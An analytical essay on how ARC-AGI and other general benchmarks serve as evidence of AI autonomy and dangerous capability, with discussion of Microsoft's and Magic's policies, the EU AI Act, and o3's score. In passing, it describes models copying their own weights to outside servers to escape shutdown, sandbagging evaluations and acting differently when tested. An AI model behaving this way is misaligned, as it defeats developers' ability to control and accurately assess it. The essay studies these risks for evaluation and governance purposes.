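# Generalisation benchmarks as evidence about AI autonomy and dangerous capabilities

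## What generalisation benchmarks measure and how a score becomes evidence of danger

A generalisation benchmark is meant to measure how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system handles problems unlike those in its training. The best-known are in the ARC-AGI series (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with a collection of small visual puzzles. Chollet wanted to measure progress towards general intelligence. Companies, independent evaluators and regulators have since also used such scores as evidence about whether a model could act autonomously, automate AI research or cause serious harm.

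Dangerous-capability and autonomy evaluations are more direct tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyber-attack. An autonomy evaluation tests whether a model can pursue long tasks without human help, including AI research or copying itself. Developers tie these tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. But direct tests are expensive and sometimes unsafe, and nobody has yet built a good one for some threats, so people often rely partly on a general benchmark score instead. How much weight that score deserves depends on what it measures and on several further assumptions that have little to do with the benchmark's puzzles.

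### Skill and the ability to acquire it

For most of its history, the AI field measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as playing chess or Go or answering exam questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, Chollet objected that skill at one task reveals little about a system's intelligence. A developer with enough money can keep improving a program's play at one game by writing in more knowledge of the game or giving the program more practice, yet the program may still be useless at every other game. A child who has played a few dozen games of draughts plays far worse than the best draughts program but is much better at learning a new game.

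Chollet therefore defined intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, quotes his definition on its website as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The scope is the range of tasks under consideration. Priors are whatever the system has built in before it meets a task, and experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalisation difficulty depends on how far the test problems differ from that practice.

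The paper makes this precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the shortest program that fits all the practice cases, and see how much of the full solution is still missing. That missing share is the generalisation difficulty. If the practice cases already pin down everything, the difficulty is zero, and success counts for nothing however impressive it looks. Leaving out the weights that Chollet attaches to different tasks and training histories, one task contributes to a system's intelligence roughly as follows:

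generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system that reaches a given level after three examples therefore ranks above one that needed three million to get there.

Chollet's definition is a ratio with prior knowledge and experience in the denominator, but a benchmark score records only the percentage of problems solved. The ARC puzzles try to hold the denominator fixed by requiring very little prior knowledge and supplying only a handful of examples each. This works as long as developers do not add experience of their own, for instance by training a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles. If they do, the score goes up, but the quantity Chollet defined may not.

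### A puzzle worked through

An ARC task consists of a few demonstrations and a test. Each demonstration is a pair of grids of coloured cells, one before and one after some unstated transformation. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new input grid. In the data files, whole numbers stand for the colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature example on grids of two cells by two, here with a slash between the upper and the lower row:

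| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In demonstration 1, a single 1 in the top left corner turns into a grid full of 1s. Many rules would do that. The output might always be 1s, the top left cell might spread over the grid, or any coloured cell might. Demonstration 2 rules out the first two rules, because it contains no 1s and its top left cell is empty. Demonstration 3 fits the third rule. But the coloured cell is in the left-hand column in every demonstration, so a solver could settle on "fill the grid with the colour in the left column" and be right every time so far.

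The test input has an 8 at the bottom right, a colour and position that appear in none of the demonstrations. The left-column rule now fails because it has nothing to copy. The simpler rule, that the one coloured cell fills the whole grid, gives four 8s, which is correct. This is a very small example of generalisation, because the solver has to pick, among the rules that fit the demonstrations, the one that also holds in a case they did not cover.

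However, a correct answer does not fully show which rule the solver used. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, but a program that treated them as quantities and filled the grid with the largest number, or with the sum of all four cells, would also produce four 8s and get full marks.

Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In one public task, the input is a three-by-three grid and the output is nine by nine. The programmer Ciro Santilli has written out the steps of a solution, starting from the sizes. An output three times as wide and as high suggests a three-by-three arrangement of blocks. Each block is either blank or a copy of the input, depending on the corresponding input cell. The later version, ARC-AGI-2, has tasks that combine several rules. One requires the solver to crop the picture to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and then fit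 each into the hole of the same shape.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives a solver two attempts at each test grid, and one of them must match the stored answer exactly. An attempt with a single wrong cell out of several hundred fails.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which every task is unique, so that nobody can prepare for it. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only basic notions that people have from early childhood, such as object persistence and counting. Every task in the test sets was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, and in a sample of 407 participants, performance had no clear relation to occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This last result is decent evidence that, among humans at least, the puzzles measure something other than specialist training. It does not automatically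 carry over to AI systems, which, unlike the human participants, may have practised on a million grids.

Static puzzles leave out much of what people mean by autonomy, since the solver receives all the information at once and knows what to produce. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents an interactive successor that resembles a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. It must explore to find out what the keys do, work out how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The foundation grades a system by how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time, so blind trial and error scores badly.

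The foundation calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy", so a score on such games looks closer to the worries about autonomous AI than a score on still pictures. AI systems went from under 1% to nearly 100% on the benchmark in about six months. But goal-setting here means discovering a goal that a designer put in the game. The games don't test whether a system adopts goals that nobody gave it.

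### The threats that evaluators test for

Three threats come up again and again in discussions of autonomy: automated AI research, autonomous replication, and action outside human control.

If models can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build models that do it even better, and progress may become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its most advanced models, lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It says self-improvement capabilities could create new challenges for human control.

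Autonomous replication means that a model creates and maintains copies of itself without help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) splits it into exfiltration and adaptation. In exfiltration, the model copies its own weights, the very large file of numbers that defines it, to an outside server without permission. In adaptation, it adjusts to its new surroundings. A model that could do both would be hard to switch off, because it would be running on machines its developer doesn't own.

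Definitions of loss of control differ. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and also autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Uuk and colleagues consider control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which is a much lower threshold. A model that behaves erratically but is easy to shut down could be out of control by their definition and not by OpenAI's, so when someone cites a score as evidence about loss of control, it helps to know which definition they are using.

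In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the risks of AI were going to grow. He wrote that models already had superhuman abilities at breaking into and out of computer systems (Fortune, 2026). He also thought the distinction between people misusing AI agents and agents misbehaving on their own was becoming less clear as models became able to work alone for long periods.

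Testing has lagged in some areas more than others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as research categories, for which the company is still developing both threat models and evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evaluations of self-replication. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as tests for prerequisites of evading human control and finds that some of these capabilities are improving. A test for a prerequisite is only indirect evidence of danger, and a generalisation benchmark is even less direct evidence.

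### Why use a general score at all

There are strong practical reasons to use grid puzzles instead of testing dangerous capabilities directly. A realistic test of whether a model can escape from its developer's computers has to let it try, and the more realistic the test, the worse the outcome if the model succeeds. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Solving grid puzzles does no damage, and a short program can check the answers, so no expert has to judge them.

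Public benchmarks also make it easier to compare models from different companies, because every model is tested on the same problems, whereas developers often build dangerous-capability evaluations for their own models. Chollet and colleagues sorted the ARC-AGI-2 tasks so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the published and unpublished sets, which means a result on one set can stand in for a result on another.

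Another problem is contamination, the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It affects any exam whose questions are on the internet. ARC Prize does not publish its official test problems, which include a private set and a semi-private set that it sends to commercial models when it tests them. This makes memorising harder, though not impossible. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors in four contests received some 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each score revealed a little about those tasks, and this information accumulated over the contests.

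The most interesting reason is early warning. If a specific danger requires a general ability, a general test might detect that ability before anyone can test for the danger itself. The ARC Prize Foundation makes roughly this claim. It says that ARC-AGI-1 was for a time the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and that coding agents and much wider automation followed. This account calls for some caution because it comes from the test's makers, was given after the fact, and describes a single success. If the benchmark did detect something early, it was reasoning, which is useful for nearly everything, including harmless work.

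### From score to risk

Inferring danger from a benchmark result takes three steps: from the score to an ability, from the ability to a dangerous capability, and from the capability to a risk in the world. Each step can fail even if the others hold. Uuk and colleagues adopt three kinds of validity from earlier work on AI measurement, which they later use to grade published studies. These match the three steps fairly well.

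Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and it protects the step from score to ability. People tend to skip this step because a score looks like a reading from an instrument. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is really an inference, and that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. Most benchmark reports rest on the simplest such theory, classical test theory, in which

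observed score = true score + random error

and the errors cancel out over many questions. For people that is reasonable. AI systems, as Jo and Wilson point out, also make errors of another kind, which depend on how the evaluator phrased the question, on the settings of the model and on the surrounding context. Such errors are systematic and do not cancel. To put invented numbers on it, take a model that can solve 60 puzzles in 100, and suppose that it receives the grids in a format that costs it 15 of them. It will score about 45% however often the evaluator repeats the test, and the repetition will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

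A model's score depends in large part on the harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and actions during a test. Building a good harness is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

The choice of theory can change a model's measured ability even when nobody disputes the answers. In item response theory, which is common in modern exams, every question has a difficulty *b* and a figure *a* for how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. The chance that a candidate of ability *θ* answers correctly is σ(*aθ* − *b*), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Two models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates, because the estimate depends on which questions they got wrong.

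A score can also overstate the ability a benchmark is meant to test. In the first competition on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries from that 2020 competition and found that together they had solved 49% of the tasks. Most of these solutions used variants of brute-force search, which involves hardly any abstract reasoning because the program tries enormous numbers of candidate rules until one fits.

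A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of an ability. This matters when inferring a dangerous capability from a test score, because a dangerous capability usually combines several abilities. To copy itself to an outside server and stay there, a model would have to find its weights, get past the security around them, obtain a machine to run on and keep that machine going. ARC's grid puzzles test none of these skills. Inferring from ARC scores that a model could replicate itself therefore requires an extra premise, perhaps that a system which learns new things quickly will also learn these skills, or that it already knows enough about computers. That premise may well be true, but it concerns computers and security, so puzzle results can't support it.

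External validity is whether results hold outside the test, above all in real use, and the step from capability to risk depends on it. To assess it, Uuk and colleagues check for unrealistic conditions, narrow samples of models or tasks, and signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They also include elicitation here, although poor elicitation undermines the first step in the chain too, so the steps and the kinds of validity do not match exactly.

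Even a capability that holds up outside the laboratory is not yet a risk. Uuk and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it is inclined to do (its propensities). Safeguards also matter, because good enough ones may keep a system with bad inclinations under control. Researchers have listed properties that a system would need for loss of control to occur, including agency, deception and replication, but nobody has shown that a system with all of them would escape control, and there is no tested model of how they combine.

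### Rule-in, rule-out and trend evidence

The same score can support different arguments. Rule-in evidence is a result, usually a high score, used to argue that a model has a dangerous capability, while rule-out evidence is a result, usually a low score, used to argue that a model lacks one. Trend evidence is a change in scores from one model to the next, used to judge how fast an ability is growing and when a danger might arise.

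Trends are hard to extrapolate on tests like these. The winning score on ARC-AGI-1 was about 20% in 2020, and the best score was still only around 34% in early 2024, although developers had made their language models more than 10,000 times larger. A forecaster extrapolating from those scores would have expected several more years of slow progress. Before the end of 2024, competition entries passed 50% and a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%. Soon after that, the benchmark approached saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models, which left little trend to extrapolate.

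The logic of rule-in and rule-out evidence is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability. Models that have it score high on a generalisation benchmark 95% of the time, and models that lack it score high 30% of the time.

In a group of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, of which 190 score high and 10 score low. Of the 800 that lack it, 240 score high and 560 score low. The capability is therefore present in 190 of the 430 high scorers, so a high score raises the chance that a model has it from 20% to about 44%. It is present in only 10 of the 570 low scorers, so a low score cuts the chance to about 2%. On this benchmark, a low score is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability than a high score is that a model has it.

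If the dangerous models score high only half the time and the other assumptions stay the same, 100 of the 200 dangerous models end up among the low scorers, along with the same 560 harmless ones. The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is then 100 in 660, or about 15%, which is not much lower than the 20% estimate before the test.

| Capable models that score high | Incapable models that score high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
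|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

The bottom row shows that a high score is a good alarm only if harmless models hardly ever score high. That condition is hard for a test of general ability to meet, because developers are trying to make harmless models generally capable. Using a low score to rule out danger looks more promising, but it depends on how often a dangerous model would score low.

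A dangerous model might score low on a generalisation benchmark because of poor elicitation, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The simplest reason is that the danger does not require the ability being measured. If a model can mount a cyber-attack without being good at unfamiliar puzzles, its puzzle score will be low and the attack will still work. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the danger requires the measured ability. Adding a second benchmark of the same type does not help much. If the danger does not require the ability, a dangerous model will fail both tests for the same reason, so the second failure is not fresh evidence.

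Each threat has to be judged separately for whether it requires this ability, and some may not. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in any domain that their training covers well and that gives them exact feedback on whether an answer is right. The ARC Prize Foundation regards this as a limitation, since people can reason about things they know little about. But much hacking meets both conditions, because there is a large public literature on software flaws and an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in succeeded. Some AI research does too. Making a training program run faster is well documented and easy to check, so a model that is poor at novel problems might still be very good at it. A low score on unfamiliar problems would be stronger evidence about a model's ability to invent a new kind of training method.

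## Policies and laws that use general scores to decide when to test for danger

A general score may be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, even if it is poor evidence of any particular danger. Proper dangerous-capability testing takes weeks of skilled work, and large companies build more models than they could test that way. Some developers, and now the European Union (EU), therefore use general scores to sort models first. A score can be a trigger, where a high result leads to dangerous-capability tests, or a filter, where a low result exempts the model from some of them. None of the rules discussed here names an ARC-AGI benchmark, but several refer to abilities that those benchmarks are meant to measure, such as reasoning, planning and learning new tasks.

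### A fixed score on a coding test

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for writing software, published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in 2024. The policy required Magic to draw up a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations only if one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of problems from programming competitions, or passed a threshold on Magic's private coding tests. Magic then had to have the evaluations ready before developing the model much further or releasing it.

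The 50% threshold reflected the performance of the best public models in mid-2024, which scored a little less than that. A Magic model above the threshold would therefore have been about as good at coding as anything on the market. The underlying assumption is that a model no better than those already in wide use is unlikely to bring a new danger. That is reasonable for a model that is behind in every area, but LiveCodeBench only covers coding. Coding skill is highly relevant to cyber-attacks and automated AI research, both of which Magic was worried about, but much less relevant to biological weapons, which the company also considered.

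A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1, a model that anyone can download, scored about 66% on LiveCodeBench, so 50% was no longer a frontier score. Magic's trigger had become unintentionally low, which is safer than too high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still counted Magic's policy among twelve that developers had published by March 2025. There seems to be no public record of the trigger ever being activated.

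METR has also written a template, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, for developers in Magic's position. A developer using it sets a "General Capability Threshold" and runs only low-cost evaluations while its models are well behind the leading ones, or behind any model known to be hazardous. The developer treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk only if it stays below the threshold and meets several other conditions. This is more cautious than relying on the score alone.

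### Microsoft's leading indicators

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists six areas of general ability that the company regards as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long inputs, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and a combined category of autonomy, planning and tool use. Microsoft tests these abilities with a group of benchmarks that it calls leading indicators. It runs them several times during training, again before release, and at least every six months.

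If a model shows "frontier capabilities" on these tests, Microsoft carries out a deeper assessment, in which evaluators test directly for dangerous capabilities, make serious efforts to elicit them, and rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each. On autonomy, a model rates low if it can only do a few basic tasks of under an hour. It rates high if it can complete a range of tasks equivalent to several days of human work and recover from complex errors, and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the human cost. Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards before release. Models without frontier capabilities don't receive the deeper assessment and remain under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. Anthropic also uses a general capability index, as evidence on its own threshold for automated research.

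The 2026 text explains part of the reasoning. For each threat, Microsoft looks for technical bottlenecks in the ways harm could occur, and it uses the leading indicators to rule out some scenarios early. This is the right way to use a low score, but the framework doesn't name the benchmarks or match them to particular bottlenecks, so an outsider can't check whether the argument works for any given threat.

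Microsoft has also changed what triggers a deeper assessment. The first version of the framework, from February 2025, defined "frontier capabilities" as either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six areas or results beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that merely equalled the best existing ones would not have met this definition, even if those were already dangerous. The current version still requires a deeper assessment of any model with frontier capabilities, but it no longer defines the term and gives no score or comparison for deciding whether a model has them. The change log doesn't mention this change.

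Other changes pull in different directions:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft must screen | Those it expects to have frontier capabilities, and any trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier-model rules in the EU, California or New York, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
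| Loss of control | Not on the list of tracked dangers | On the list, but without thresholds |

The first change probably increases the number of models covered, because the EU's presumption starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. The second gives the general benchmarks more weight, because they are now the only tests that Microsoft must repeat on a fixed schedule.

Neither version mentions a case where a leading indicator triggered a deeper assessment. Both describe general benchmarks as the most useful early sign now available, and Microsoft intends to replace them with more direct tests as evaluations mature.

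### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

Company policies like these are largely voluntary, and most fall short of the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve developers against 65 criteria, with a median score of 18%. A policy that combined the best commitment any developer made on each criterion would score 54%.

The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies with such models have extra duties to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model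 has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Annex XIII lists the model's size, its training data, the computing power used and the kinds of input and output it handles, followed by benchmarks and other evaluations of capability. For these evaluations, the Commission has to consider how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new and distinct tasks, and how autonomous it is. Adaptability to new tasks is close to what Chollet set out to measure with ARC. But the Annex sets no pass mark for any of these criteria, so a benchmark result is only one item in an overall judgement. A model with a low score can still qualify in some other way.

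The assumption linking ability to danger is in the Act's preamble. According to Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". But a benchmark might predict the breadth of a model's abilities very well and still be a poor guide to whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from many benchmarks. The method, principal components analysis, takes a table of models and their scores and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Benchmarks on which the same models do well get large weights, and the sum can serve as a measure of general capability.

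Combining benchmark scores into a weighted sum reduces the effect of noise in any single benchmark, but it can hide an unusual skill. Suppose that nine benchmarks rise and fall together, while a tenth, on hacking, varies independently of them. After the usual rescaling, the first principal component gives the hacking test almost no weight, so a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else gets a mediocre score. A second component could capture the hacking skill, but somebody would then have to decide what score on it is dangerous.

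The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 51. Enforcement has changed. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. She objects that companies still partly decide what counts as "frontier" and when an evaluation is conclusive, and that the law doesn't make them disclose that these are decisions.

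It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model under Annex XIII. Safety incidents, not benchmark scores, prompted its first known enforcement work. Euronews covered this in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

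### Models that count as similarly safe

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one it has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer may infer that it poses less biological risk.

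The EU has built a version of this into the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, if it meets these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
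- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The company must leave a safety margin for measurement error and justify its conclusion to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that risk, before release or in later monitoring. If the model is similarly safe on every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report and may not have to publish a summary of the report. It must still run its own evaluations. If the model scores above the reference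 model by more than a minor amount, the usual rules apply.

A reference model must normally have passed the code's full risk assessment. But a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without it if the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

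A second exemption based on comparison lets a company skip the code's security measures for a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. This reasoning holds if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters, but the code does not specify how to compare two models that are each better at different things.

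There is no sign yet of a change to these provisions. Signatories met the AI Office on 17 July 2026 and discussed monitoring deployed models and clauses that let a company take more risk when a competitor does, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. No public tally shows how often companies have relied on the similarly-safe rule.

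### How low to set the trigger

After a false alarm, a company spends time and money testing a harmless model. This expense is real but limited, since the code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A missed alarm can be much worse, because a dangerous model may reach the public without the safeguards it needs. This is a strong reason to set triggers low and accept many needless tests.

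How low depends on how many needless tests it takes to catch one more dangerous model. Take again an invented group of 1,000 models, of which 200 have a dangerous capability, and suppose that the company can choose between several cut-off scores:

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models tested |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 80 |
| Middle | 10 | 240 |
| Low | 2 | 560 |
| None (test every model) | 0 | 800 |

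Lowering the trigger from high to middle catches 50 more dangerous models but adds 160 needless tests, or about three for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low adds 40 needless tests for each extra catch, and going from the low trigger to testing every model adds 120. So if missing a dangerous model is more than 120 times as bad as running a needless test, the company should test every model. For a capability that could cause mass casualties, that threshold seems very low.

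The argument for a low trigger can therefore become an argument for testing every model, with no trigger at all. A trigger is still useful because most models are not that likely to be dangerous. If only 2 of the 1,000 models had the capability, and the scores were otherwise just as informative, moving from the middle trigger to the low one would add about 5,000 needless tests for each extra dangerous model caught. Microsoft makes a similar case for screening, since it builds many models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced ability. A general score is a sensible way to set aside models that nobody had much reason to suspect, but a poor reason not to test a company's most capable new model.

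The calculation also assumes that the deeper tests find every dangerous capability. If they find only half, finding each additional one takes twice as many tests, and some of the money would be better spent on improving the tests.

### Where a low trigger does not help

When a benchmark is saturated, nearly every new model passes a fixed threshold such as Magic's, which leads to needless testing. Saturation is more dangerous when a rule compares a new model with an old one. If the old model scores 97% and the new one 98%, the code's benchmark condition may treat them as equal within the margin of error, although the new model could be far more capable on harder problems.

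Microsoft guards against this by using only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. The rule is sound, but benchmarks need to be checked against it constantly. AI systems saturated ARC-AGI-3 in about six months, the longest interval Microsoft allows between screenings, so a benchmark that is suitable at one screening could be useless by the next.

Contamination follows the same pattern. It raises scores, so with a fixed trigger it mostly causes false alarms, though it may also lead a company to dismiss a real alarm as memorisation. When a new model is compared with an older one, contamination of the older model can hide an improvement. For example, the older model might solve 50% of fresh problems but score 65% because it saw some of the test in training. A new model that solves 60% without that help is more capable but scores five points lower, so the company could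 in good faith treat it as no more dangerous than its predecessor.

Both kinds of rule miss models whose dangerous skill is narrow, and lowering the trigger helps little. A lower trigger catches dangerous models that score somewhat below the old one, for instance because of poor elicitation, but it still misses a model that has a very low general score and a dangerous skill that doesn't depend on general ability. This is a practical concern because models that scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 were already skilled at cyber-attacks.

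Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected material, can produce such a skill. Microsoft requires a new screening of a fine-tuned model only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A developer could probably make a model much better at one dangerous subject with far less than that. Microsoft does repeat the deeper assessment if fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability, but only for models that have already had that assessment.

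The better remedy is to use simple tests of the dangerous skills alongside the general tests. The code partly does this, because its comparison covers one risk at a time and uses benchmarks relevant to that risk. A short virology exam or a set of simple hacking exercises would identify many specialist models that a reasoning test misses, but only in the subjects those tests cover.

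## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1: a reasoning score read as a warning

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of a new reasoning model, o3, on the first version of the benchmark. The score is the best-known ARC result, though no policy or law required anyone to act on it. Within weeks it appeared in the opening pages of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risk backed by 30 countries. Four months after the test, OpenAI released a model under the same name, and evaluators measured its autonomy directly, so the warning can be compared with what followed.

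### The jump

Until then, the language models behind chatbots had made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The o3 preview scored 75.7% within the $10,000-per-run cost limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

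Both scores are for the 100 unpublished puzzles in the semi-private set, which a company could in principle keep once ARC Prize has sent them to its model. ARC Prize also ran o3 on 400 published evaluation puzzles, where it scored 82.8% and 91.5%. Its scores on the unpublished puzzles were four to seven points lower. If o3 had mostly been recalling published answers, the gap should have been much larger.

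OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, a collection of puzzles separate from the test. The rules allowed this because the set exists for practice, but some of the jump from GPT-4o may reflect familiarity with the format. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much difference the training made.

### What the answers cost

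OpenAI spent the extra computing power on more attempts, 1,024 samples per puzzle instead of six. The costs in dollars have changed since publication because the preview never had a price of its own. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first figure, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize now uses the price of a later model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For the semi-private set, this gives:

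| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens used | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost of the run | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The expensive setting solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. People had solved ARC puzzles for ARC Prize at about $5 each. Chollet expected the price gap to close quickly and advised readers to plan for that. Even a high price is little reassurance about danger, because a government or a large company can easily pay $4,560 for an answer that matters to it.

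It is less clear how o3's accuracy compared with people's. Chollet thought it was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmarks, puts people near 100% on every version. That can't be true of the average person on ARC-AGI-2, where typical members of the public scored 60%, according to a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. A figure near 100% fits a group of people who pool their answers, or one very able person. If the average on ARC-AGI-1 was also well below 100%, the preview may already have outscored many people.

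### From a puzzle score to AI risk

Chollet called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way that no GPT model had. His explanation was that older language models store a vast number of small programs, learned from human writing, and fetch whichever one suits the prompt. They fail when no stored program fits. He guessed that o3 builds a new program by searching through many possible chains of thought, which are written-out steps of reasoning, while another model judges which of them look promising. This was speculation about a system whose workings OpenAI had not published, and he said so. (A later study using another puzzle set, ConceptARC, examined whether o3's correct answers came from the intended rules.)

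He did not infer any danger from the score. He also did not think o3 was a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score perhaps under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, connected o3's ARC-AGI result to risk. The report's 96 experts had stopped writing on 5 December 2024, about two weeks before the o3 announcement, so he added a note at the front. In it, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on "a key abstract reasoning test" that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. A chart in the note shows ARC-AGI alongside tests of mathematics and programming.

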